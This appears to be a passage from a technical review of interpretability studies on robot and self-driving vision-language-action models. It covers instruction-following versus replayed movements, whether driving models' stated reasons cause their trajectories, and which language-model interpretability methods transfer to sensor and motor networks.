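| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | – | 97.0% → 0.0% |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT picks up the right object almost every time. It must be inferring the task from the scene, so its 100% success rate with the correct instruction is not evidence that it follows the instruction. Policies also perform almost as well without instructions on other benchmarks. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

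A drop in success doesn't prove that a model understands its instruction either. SmolVLA's success rate on the Object tasks fell from 89.2% to zero when the instruction was empty, and it also failed all 12 attempts with an irrelevant instruction. It may have needed the words to identify the task, or it may have failed because it had never seen such text. On the easy tasks of MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, a different version of SmolVLA succeeded 82% of the time with no instruction and 85% with the correct one.

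Negation is a better test because it reverses the instruction's meaning using familiar words. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of attempts, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally. With only 30 attempts, the difference is probably chance, but the model clearly didn't act on the "do not". In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that VLAs were largely insensitive to changes in the instruction, and *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes policies that repeat well-learned behaviour whatever the instruction.

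Linear probes on the late layers could still identify, with over 99% accuracy, which kind of instruction a model had received. Information about the instruction therefore reaches these layers, but detecting something in the input with a probe doesn't show that the model understood it.

### Which words change the predicted motion

Removing the whole instruction is a blunt test, so Wulff and Cangelosi altered single words. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO's longer tasks and made five kinds of change:

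- replacing a word with a synonym ("mug" with "cup")
- replacing it with a broader term ("butter" with "dairy product")
- reversing a direction ("left" to "right")
- naming a random object that wasn't in the scene, such as a trombone
- deleting the instruction

Reversing directions in the instruction had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. Deleting the instruction also had a strong effect, especially in GR00T's late layers. Substituting synonyms or broader terms had little effect, as we would want from a model that understands them. But naming an absent object also had little effect. In GR00T, asking for a trombone had almost the same effect as using a synonym. The models can't have been strictly searching the image for the named object, because a trombone would then have disrupted them far more than a synonym.

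Directions may matter more because they add information that the scene doesn't provide. If there are two plates on the table, the robot needs the word "left" to identify which one is meant, but if there is only one mug, it doesn't need the noun. This explanation would fit the results of the tests with empty instructions, though Wulff and Cangelosi didn't test it.

In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in about the first ten of the action module's 32 layers, and for directions they peaked at layers 3, 5 and 7. In π0.5, they were strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and again after layer 12, with a peak for directions at layer 1. Most of these figures come from attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. The GR00T results are more reliable because the two methods agreed for GR00T but not for π0.5.

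The measure $\mathcal{M}$ was the error relative to the original demonstration, so a model that correctly followed a reversed direction would score as badly as one that was merely confused by it. These results therefore show where words influence the motion, but not whether they influence it correctly.

### From the goal to the movement

If the instruction selects a movement, changing the goal at some place in the network should change the whole task. To find that place, Grant and colleagues first replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 attempts. Adding a single direction to the instruction tokens at layer 2 of the vision-language part raised the number of successes to 113, compared with 139 with the real instruction and 6 with a random direction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in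 OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

Editing a model's internal features can also override the written instruction. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, used a sparse autoencoder to replace the features of one goal word in π0.5 with those of another. In one scene, the robot picked up the bowl from the cabinet in 20 of 20 attempts, although the instruction still contained the word "stove". Results varied widely between scenes and layers, and adding a fixed vector without the autoencoder worked about as well. Removing one feature at a time left the success rate at 80% or higher in 39 of 40 cases, so a goal seems to be spread over many features.

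Edits at deeper layers are more interesting, because an edit at the first layer is almost the same as changing the word. Editing the goal word redirected the robot up to layer 6 for locations but only up to layer 2 for object names. Replacing the whole instruction and the image tokens worked up to layer 13. By the middle layers, the goal has apparently moved from the word into the image tokens, which agrees with the image route Zhang and colleagues found by cutting connections.

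Grant and colleagues argue that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert turns it into coordinates. When they injected activations into SmolVLA's expert, the arm reached for the wrong place, whereas injecting them into the vision-language part mostly made it stall. The evidence for π0.5 is weaker. Probes identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy at best from the vision-language part and 66.4% from the expert.

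*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) suggests that the boundary lies earlier. Its experiment does separate objects from places. Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the robot is told to pick up the apple. The researchers copy in activations from a run in which the fruits are swapped and the robot is told to pick up the banana. If the copied activations encode an object, the arm should go right, to the banana. If they encode a position, it should go left, where the banana was in the other run.

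In π0.5 and two other VLAs, the early and middle layers of the noun's token determined which object the arm chose. Later layers held the object's position in the text tokens after the noun and, in π0.5, also in the image tokens. The action expert read this information mainly from a narrow band of layers. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts when its action expert could read only layers 14 to 16, and in 64 of 100 when it could read all 18. So the vision-language part appears to determine both what to pick up and where the arm should go. The patching tests covered only the movement predicted at the start of each attempt, when both objects were in view.

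This makes it unlikely that pure replay explains how VLAs work in general. If a model looked up a stored position for each instruction, swapping the fruits would not change the position represented in its later layers. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations seem to both follow the instruction and replay a movement, and what the arm does depends on which influence is stronger.

### How far an object can move

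How much a robot follows its instruction rather than replaying a movement depends partly on how far the objects have moved. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects to new places on the table and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached all the objects that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those that had moved further. The figures for π0 were 42.5%, zero and zero. This is consistent with the UR10e arm, which followed a shift of 10 to 15 centimetres when nobody interfered with it. A robot can still fail a task after reaching the object, as when a five-centimetre shift of the basket led to the soup ending up on the floor.

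The model already has some of the missing ability. At each step of π0.5's motion generation, Zhang and colleagues strengthened the contribution of the image route and removed that of the direct route from instruction to action. Without retraining, this raised success on the Object tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The change didn't help with the barbecue sauce, because the model's attention hardly distinguished the sauce from other objects. The model can therefore fail in the same way on two objects for different reasons, and only examining its internals shows which reason applies.

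The other remedy is to change the training data. As in other cases of causal confusion, more demonstrations help only if they break the misleading link, here between each instruction and a single movement. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the original demonstrations to all of them, success with swapped objects or new requests stayed at least 34 percentage points lower than on the original tasks. They then trained policies on demonstrations that paired the same instruction with different arrangements, which required different movements. On a real UR5e arm, with 400 demonstrations in either case, this raised success at unseen positions from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. *RageVLA* (2026) likewise reports that the performance of a policy trained with randomly placed objects drops far more slowly than that of π0.5 as the objects move.

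The arrangements also have to look different in the camera image. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the required movement changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. The policy could not distinguish the scenes well enough to produce the right movement, and its success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

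## Stated reasons: do driving and robot models say why they act?

Examining a policy's internals takes time and expertise, so it would be easier to read the model's own explanation of its actions. Many recent driving models, and some robot policies, write a sentence such as "Slow down for the red light" along with each planned movement. A stated reason is text that a model writes before or after an action to justify it. It is faithful only if what it names caused the action.

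### Commentary and reasoning

Text can affect an action only if the part of the system that chooses the action receives that text. In 2023, the British company Wayve released LINGO-1, which Automotive World describes as an open-loop driving commentator. According to an announcement on Business Wire, Wayve trained it on the spoken commentary of expert drivers, and people can ask it "Why did you slow down?" Because LINGO-1 doesn't control the car, its answers can only be guesses about another system's reasons. LINGO-1's successor, LINGO-2, predicts both the driving path and the commentary. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes Waymo's EMMA as another system that generates language and plans together.

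*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some networks compute both a text explanation and a trajectory from the same visual features, without the trajectory depending on the text.

In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, the trajectory can depend on the text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the vision-language part receives camera images and the car's recent motion, $x$, and writes a short text $c$ that links a driving decision to its causes. An action expert then turns random noise into a trajectory $a$ of 64 waypoints for the next 6.4 seconds:

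$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

The trajectory depends on the text but also directly on $x$. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of the action expert can attend to everything the vision-language part has stored, including the images and the past motion. The model can therefore produce a trajectory without relying on its own text, much as π0.5 has a direct route from instruction to action.

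The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. Nvidia presents the text the model generates as insight into why it made a decision. The tests described below used smaller, earlier versions.

### Rewarding agreement

Alpamayo learns to write reasons from labelled recordings of human driving. For a sudden manoeuvre, annotators look at the moment half a second before the driver reacts, list possible causes visible in the two seconds before that moment, and write a sentence connecting them to the driver's decision. Models such as GPT-5 label most of the data in a similar way. Alpamayo therefore learns to write what an observer would write about a human driver, and this step doesn't require its sentences to describe its own computation.

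Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when its text agrees with its trajectory. A program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise.

Nvidia tested this on a version with 0.5 billion parameters. Rewarding only the quality of the text, as graded by another AI model, raised the grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered agreement between the text and the car's trajectory from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85 without lowering the grade.

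Agreement between a model's text and its trajectory is not evidence that the text caused the trajectory, because both can follow from the same image. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* A faithful model must pass every check of consistency between image, text and action, but a model can pass them all and still compute its action by a route that bypasses the text. They trained a planner on five such checks. On German roads, 61.4% of its outputs were consistent, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded for accurate trajectories, while its average error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. By their own argument, the gain in consistency doesn't prove that the text caused the motion.

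### Editing the reason

To test for cause, researchers can change the text and leave the images alone. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving VLAs, for example by changing "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to the mirror image of that sentence. Since any new wording might disturb a model, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

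$D$ is the average distance between two trajectories. The table gives $\Delta$ in metres. For scale, the last column shows how far blanking the cameras moved the trajectory. ORION's figures come from a different dataset than the others.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
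| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

The absence of normal text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than a change in its meaning did. This is unsurprising for ORION, whose planner receives an internal planning token instead of the written words. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the text changed almost nothing, but a false decision in the text moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres. The images and the text probably lead to the same decision in most scenes, so the model can do without the text, and the text's influence shows only when it contradicts the images.

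Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because its largest effect was a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, and nudging right instead of left may move a car by only a metre or two. A much stronger effect could also be dangerous. Foutter and colleagues' strict definition requires that overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" produce a right turn, whatever the images contain. A car built to that standard would drive at a pedestrian if its text wrongly described the road as clear.

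Other tests of Alpamayo 1.5 gave conflicting results. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, replaced the model's text in one scene and found that the trajectory never changed. VLADriveBench, a simulator study cited by Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) in *Drive the Thoughts*, found that the text affects this model's actions, but not ORION's. The single scene is much weaker evidence than the simulator study and the 349 driving events that Manalu and colleagues used.

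Text can also improve driving without explaining it. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found that Alpamayo-R1's trajectory error was 11.8% lower on average when it wrote its text than when they cut the text off after one token. Some of this gain may come from the extra computation rather than the words, since replacing the model's text with dots changed the trajectory only slightly more than paraphrasing it did (see table).

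### Explanations of black images

Another test is to remove the images and see whether the model's explanations get worse. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes, and used it to test 12 vision-language models with normal, damaged and completely black images. With black images, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open questions about what would happen next and what the car should do. On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, it was right 59.0% of the time with images and 59.5% without. Some models depended much more on the images, such as the largest version of Qwen2-VL, which fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

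Xie and colleagues explain that the models could guess the answers from the questions, which often name the camera and the object's position in its image. An older model, GPT-3.5, graded the open-ended answers, so the high scores may partly reflect lenient grading. The benchmark also tests answers to questions rather than planned trajectories, but it shows that a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model used the image.

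Newer driving models do better on a related test. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase the object a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. In 425 such cases across three models, the model's new text no longer treated the object as present.

Noticing that an object has gone is easier than describing a scene correctly. When Yu and colleagues checked 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, they judged 50 unreliable, 43 of them because the text relied on something the video didn't support. One text called a vehicle in the next lane the "lead vehicle". Of the texts about keeping the lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

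### Comparing the text with the motion

The car may not do what the model wrote, even when the model describes the scene correctly. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes.

The figure for Alpamayo probably overstates the problem. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. When Yu and colleagues had people judge the motion in the context of the road, 74 of the 100 trajectories with reliable texts matched the stated manoeuvre.

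AutoVLA's trajectory nearly always went the way its text indicated, yet rewriting the decision in that text moved the trajectory by only about a quarter of a metre. The text agreed with the driving but did not influence it much. Someone who checked only for agreement would have rated the text as highly trustworthy.

Foutter and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5's text and trajectory together by adding hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of them and in its trajectory in 15.4%, but the two responses matched in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. The artificial images were unfamiliar to the model, so the low rates are weak evidence about its driving on real roads.

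### A pedestrian who made no difference

Suppose a car approaches a crossing, and its driving model writes "pedestrian ahead" and plans to stop after 20 metres. Engineers erase the pedestrian from every frame and rerun the model with all other inputs and the random noise unchanged. The plan stays the same, so the pedestrian wasn't necessary for it. To find out what was necessary, they should look at the new text.

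If the model still writes "pedestrian ahead", it may have learned to write this at any crossing. The false text may even cause the car to stop. The engineers can test this by replacing the text with "the road is clear, proceed". If the car then drives on, the text controlled the motion, and the error arose when the model turned the image into text.

If the model's stated reason is now a red light, the pedestrian and the light may each have been enough to cause the original plan to stop. The engineers can remove the light as well, then put back only the pedestrian. If the car drives on with both removed and stops when the pedestrian returns, the pedestrian was a real reason to stop, and the original explanation merely left out the light.

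If the car stops even with both gone, its past motion is a likely cause, since a car that was already braking may keep braking, as in the copycat problem. To test this, the engineers can replace the motion history with one of constant speed. If the car then drives past a visible pedestrian, "pedestrian ahead" described the scene correctly but wasn't why the car yielded.

Manalu and colleagues report a similar real case. Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After they erased the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed about the same. They don't say how often this happened.

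### Useful evidence or unearned trust?

Supporters argue that such text can help even when it is imperfect. Nvidia suggests that developers can use it to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. In the pedestrian example, it would at least give engineers an object to remove first.

A mismatch between text and motion can also signal that a trajectory is unsafe. In a study by Yu and colleagues, people first removed the unreliable texts by hand, which can't be done while a car is driving. Among the remaining texts, 7 of the 26 trajectories that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. The study's automatic monitor flagged most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms.

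Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose watching for changes in the text instead. They added noise, fog and lighting changes to 1,996 scenes. When Alpamayo-R1's text changed by even one word, its trajectory moved 5.3 times as far as when the text stayed the same. This is a correlation, and the altered images may have changed the text and the trajectory separately. The method also needs a clean image of the same scene for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have.

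The argument against relying on a model's explanations is that people may believe them for the wrong reasons. Nvidia's experiment showed that training a model to give better explanations can make those explanations less accurate about the car's motion. After a crash, an investigator who believed the explanation "pedestrian ahead" might conclude that the car had braked for the pedestrian and never examine the motion history.

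For engineers, the benefits seem to outweigh this risk, because they can rerun the model and test its stated reasons. Investigators can do the same if they have the model and the recorded inputs, but otherwise they can only treat the text as a lead. Passengers can't test it, so the worry about unearned trust is most serious for them. But these studies measured models rather than passengers, so they don't show how much people would be misled.

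Developers can also design a system so that the text helps choose the action. Yu and colleagues describe a method for tabletop robots in which the model writes a plan and proposes several movements. A simulator predicts the result of each movement, and a vision-language model picks one whose result matches the plan. Because the choice depends on the plan, any mistake in the plan would also affect the action.

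## Where methods from language models break down

Engineers who can't trust a model's stated reasons have to examine its internals, and most tools for this come from research on language models. These tools rely on six assumptions that hold fairly well for text but often fail for sensor readings and motor commands. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), an assumption can hold in the language part but fail in the action expert.

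### Outputs are words

A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that gives every entry in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this matrix early, to the activation $z$ of a middle layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z\,W_U)$$

If "Paris" is already the most probable word halfway through the network, the model has apparently found the answer by then. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) cautions that such readings are less accurate in models whose representations rotate from layer to layer. Newer tools try to correct for such changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that fits a separate linear map for each layer, based on how activations there affect the output. Anthropic has also trained its language model Claude to translate its own activations into text. All of these tools express their results in words.

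A lidar detector's last layer outputs positions, sizes and confidences rather than words, so applying it to a middle activation would at best give an early estimate of a box, not a concept such as "gap in the ground returns". A motor network has the same problem. In SmolVLA, activations have 960 numbers in the language part and 480 in the action expert, so the matrix that scores words doesn't fit the expert's activations.

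OpenVLA is a partial exception. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that its designers reassigned the least-used tokens of its language model to ranges of motor values. A logit lens could therefore show which movement is most likely at a middle layer, but not why. This is harder with π0-FAST. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes how FAST turns a whole sequence of movements into tokens that a separate program must decode, so a single token probably means little by itself.

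The language part of a VLA still has a vocabulary that researchers can use to interpret it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to image patches to find which words, such as "cat" or "bottle", a model associates with each one. Grant and colleagues used a vocabulary to sort the neurons in π0.5's vision-language part. The share associated with motion verbs rose from 25.8% in the first layer to 40.3% in the last. These methods don't extend to the action expert, which turns the goal into a movement.

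### Tokens are comparable

A language model's tokens are all pieces of text, and researchers sometimes average over them. For example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, work with sparse autoencoders averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. The tokens in a VLA are less alike, and include image patches, words and, in π0.5's action expert, 50 action tokens for the next 50 movements. One action token may belong to the approach and another to the grasp.

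Grant and colleagues tested whether averaging the action tokens loses information the policy needs. They trained one kind of autoencoder on individual tokens and another on their average. While the policy ran, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In the averaged version, every token received the same vector. They also tried a "temporal" autoencoder, a design from language research that is trained to give neighbouring moments similar codes. The table gives the share of successful rollouts, averaged over layers.

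| Model | No autoencoder | Per token | Averaged | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |

Averaging ruined the performance of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, barely changed SmolVLA's and improved X-VLA's. Grant and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the method separately for each architecture.

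The damage depends heavily on how the result goes back into the network, however. In a further test, they kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's change to them, which they call residual write-back. Presumably each token's activation $h_i$ then becomes

$$h_i' = h_i + \big(\mathrm{SAE}(\bar h) - \bar h\big)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average over the tokens and $\mathrm{SAE}(\bar h)$ its reconstruction. The differences between tokens survive, because every token changes by the same amount. In one matched test per model, success with averaging rose from 0.0% to 73.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% for GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% for X-VLA. There is no such result for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT, at least, the trouble came from overwriting all the tokens with one vector, so features learned from averages may still be usable.

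These tests also make the differences between architectures less certain. X-VLA scored only 3.3% in the matched test with full replacement, although the table gives an average of 80.4% over 24 layers for what should be the same procedure. The paper says both that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate averaging only with residual write-back and that all the averaged results used full replacement. Averaging may have had little effect on SmolVLA for a simpler reason. As in the injection experiments, the researchers could replace only part of each layer's output, so the rest still carried the differences between tokens.

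The choice between a per-token and an averaging autoencoder also depends on what the researcher wants to preserve. When Grant and colleagues removed the instruction from X-VLA and restored the goal by editing activations in its language part, the robot completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 attempts with a per-token autoencoder in place, but in only 2 of 90 with an averaging one. In the vision-language part of π0.5, success rates with an averaging autoencoder were 60% to 85% in the last four layers and zero in the first thirteen.

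The temporal autoencoder lowered success in all five models. In π0.5, its training raised the similarity between the codes of neighbouring moments from 0.86 to 0.997. Neighbouring moments in a robot's movement are already much alike, and the small difference between them can indicate whether the gripper is still approaching or has begun to close. Ahmed and colleagues take the opposite approach in MIND and treat the token at which a feature fires as part of the feature's meaning.

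### Good reconstruction preserves behaviour

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstruction captures. The averaging autoencoder for π0.5 had an $R^2$ above 0.95, yet success fell to 3.3%. A likely explanation is that the researchers computed $R^2$ on the averages, so the autoencoder could reproduce the average almost perfectly and still lose everything that distinguished one token from another.

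A good reconstruction can also fail for reasons other than averaging. When Grant and colleagues inserted autoencoders with an $R^2$ between 0.87 and 0.96 into the original OpenVLA, the robot completed tasks only when they used the last layer. Jin and colleagues had found much the same with a reconstruction that captured 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same 7-billion-parameter language model but outputs continuous motion, succeeded in 80.1% of attempts on average with per-token autoencoders. So the size of the model can't be the reason for the failure.

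The likely reason is again that OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per action. If the reconstruction error changes 5% of these tokens, then $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%, of the actions contain at least one wrong value. A wrong motor value moves the arm incorrectly, so these errors matter more than in a language model, where a wrong word is often a harmless synonym.

Letting more features be active at once reduces the damage. With 32 active features, π0.5 succeeded in 109 of 240 attempts across four sets of tasks and two layers. With 128, it succeeded in 205 of 240, almost the same as without an autoencoder. But anyone interpreting the policy then has to make sense of 128 features per token instead of 32.

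An autoencoder can also fail when the surroundings change. Grant and colleagues trained one on X-VLA's first layer in LIBERO. Its $R^2$ was 0.99 in LIBERO but 0.34 on a different simulated robot, the WidowX. By the middle layers, reconstructions of the WidowX activations were no better than a constant guess. An engineer who moves a robot to a new site might therefore need to train new autoencoders before trusting any of the features.

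As a standard precaution when editing features, language-model researchers compute the autoencoder's reconstruction error before the edit and add it back afterwards. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this in *Steering LLMs?*, and Jin and colleagues do much the same for robots. This keeps the policy working, but the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct still passes through the network unexplained. The failures in OpenVLA show that this part matters, even if it is small.

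### Gradients approximate interventions

Activation patching needs a separate run for each layer under test. Testing all 32 layers of GR00T N1.7's action module on 10,000 recorded steps takes 320,000 patched runs for each kind of altered instruction. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from just two forward passes and one backward pass per step:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal{M}$$

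The first factor is the change patching would make to the activation at layer $\ell$. The second is the gradient, which measures how the output score $\mathcal{M}$ responds to a tiny change there. Multiplying them assumes that the gradient stays constant between the corrupt activation and the clean one.

Attribution patching can go wrong in the same way as gradient attribution. For example, a neuron that passes on only positive values might receive an input of −1 with the altered instruction and 2 with the correct one. Patching raises its output from 0 to 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect.

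Wulff and Cangelosi ran both attribution patching and real patching on a selection of layers. The correlation between the results was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, so attribution patching was nearly as good as real patching, but it was 0.089 for π0.5. The worst errors came from instructions with reversed directions. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, attribution patching predicted almost no effect, while real patching changed the score by between about −0.05 and −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the cause is a threshold or saturation, as in the example. Reversed directions can't fully explain the poor match, though, because leaving them out raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251.

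It is tempting to blame the way these models generate motion. A flow-matching policy, the kind that both models use, starts from random noise $A^0$ and improves it in small steps. *ACG* (2025) describes the procedure, which amounts to repeating

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

where $o$ stands for what the policy observes, including the instruction, and $v_\theta$ is the direction of improvement that the network predicts. In *ACG* there are 16 steps, in π0.5 there are ten and in GR00T N1.5 four. If a patch changes the first prediction, the second step starts from a different $A$, and so on. A gradient for the finished movement has to pass back through the whole network once per step, and a threshold at any step could spoil the estimate.

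But the repeated steps cannot explain the gap that Wulff and Cangelosi found. Their score $\mathcal{M}$ measured the error of a single prediction $v_\theta$, not of the finished movement, and GR00T N1.7 also generates motion by flow matching. Something else about π0.5 must make it respond less smoothly, perhaps the attention layers that its expert shares with the vision-language part. The repeated steps are still a reason to expect attribution patching to do worse on finished movements than it did in this test. Until someone has checked it on a given model, it is safest to use it only to choose which layers to patch properly, and for π0.5 it may be a poor guide even for that.

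### One forward pass is the unit of study

Many experiments on language models involve a single prediction, such as the next word after "The capital of France is". One forward pass gives the answer and the probability of every alternative. But no single pass gives the outcome of a robot's attempt at a task. In the tests by Grant and colleagues, an attempt could last 300 steps, and the camera image at each step depended on the robot's earlier actions.

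The effect of an intervention can depend on when it is applied. When Grant and colleagues switched off features in GR00T N1.5 for a whole attempt, the success rate fell by 30.5 percentage points. It fell by 29.7 points when they switched the features off only in the early part of the attempt, and by about 14 points when they did so only in the middle or only in the late part. A researcher who studied a frame from the end of the task would have underestimated the importance of these features.

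The effect of random noise can also be mistaken for that of an intervention. In the injection experiments on π0.5, the actions in two trials with fresh noise differed from the recorded one by 2.18 and 3.73, although the recorded action had a length of only 1.03. Experimenters therefore need to use the same noise in both runs when comparing them.

Scoring by rollout deals with the problem of timing, because each attempt succeeds or fails as a whole, but it takes a lot of computing. The study by Grant and colleagues ran 420,000 rollouts, used about 10,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors and produced over seven terabytes of data. That is at most a minute and a half of processor time per rollout, but a reliable answer needs many rollouts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85%, a researcher needs nearly 700 rollouts with the intervention and as many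 without it. Testing each of 16,384 features in one layer that carefully would take about 11 million rollouts.

Small samples can also mislead if the starting layouts are too similar. On one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed all 25 attempts when the layouts came from one series of consecutive random seeds, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 attempts on the two neighbouring series. An intervention tested only on the failing series would have appeared to destroy the policy.

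Success is also a coarse measure, because an attempt that fails when the gripper misses by a centimetre counts the same as one in which the arm never moves. In π0.5, switching off the feature most closely linked to a concept had no effect on success in 54% of the combinations of concept and task. In most layers of its expert, at least 40% of such tests cut success by half or more. Researchers can recover some of the missing detail by recording the gripper's path, as several of the studies of replayed movements did.

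It makes sense to screen candidate features with tests that need little compute on recorded data, and to keep rollouts for the most promising ones. However, the screening may discard a feature whose effect builds up only over many steps.

### Somebody can read the inputs and label the features

Researchers usually name a feature in a language model by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a person or another language model what they have in common. This method works tolerably for camera images but hardly at all for radar, where the examples are range-Doppler maps. Someone who looks at twenty of these maps sees bright cells at similar distances and speeds but not what caused them. A language model has only the same maps to work from, and it may sound equally confident whether or not its answer is right.

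Even for text, labels from people's own records can work better than labels from a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to users' tags on online forum posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering with a sparse autoencoder worked almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning on a benchmark where such steering had previously done badly, though asking the model in the prompt still worked better. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also kept only features that scored well on an existing measure of suitability for steering.

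For robots, a simulator can provide such records. It tracks where the bowl is and whether the gripper is holding it at every step, so nobody has to look at the images. MIND names its features from this kind of state and tests the names on new episodes. For real radar data, the lidar and cameras on the same car could provide similar labels, showing whether there was a cyclist at the distance and speed where a feature fired. This wouldn't help with features that respond to false returns from signals that bounced off several surfaces, because the other sensors detect nothing there. A simulated radar could label those, but the labels would be only as accurate as its model of the bounces.

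Records of the true state are limited too, because they can only supply names from a list someone wrote in advance, and they can't separate two things that always occur together, such as the soup and its usual place on the table. Even when a feature matches a name, the policy may not need it. On LIBERO's Object tasks, Grant and colleagues switched off features in π0.5 that they had matched to a concept, and success stayed at 93%. When they instead switched off features chosen by their correlation with the arm's movement, success fell by 14 points.

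### What carries over

The methods that transfer best need only activations and a measurable quantity. Linear probes work on every kind of network covered so far, with the same controls as anywhere else. For example, Grant and colleagues could predict the action from π0.5's activations with an $R^2$ of 97% to 98%. When they erased the directions that the probes used, rollouts failed. This suggests that the policy depends on those directions, although erasing any direction disturbs a network somewhat.

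Activation patching also transfers if researchers patch early enough, match the noise and judge the result by rollout. Steering transfers if it changes the original activation instead of replacing it with a reconstruction. Methods for language models work much as usual on the language part of a vision-language-action model (VLA), where a single edit restored a missing goal in four of five models. But in the action expert and the sensor networks, researchers have to replace words with measured quantities such as speed or distance.

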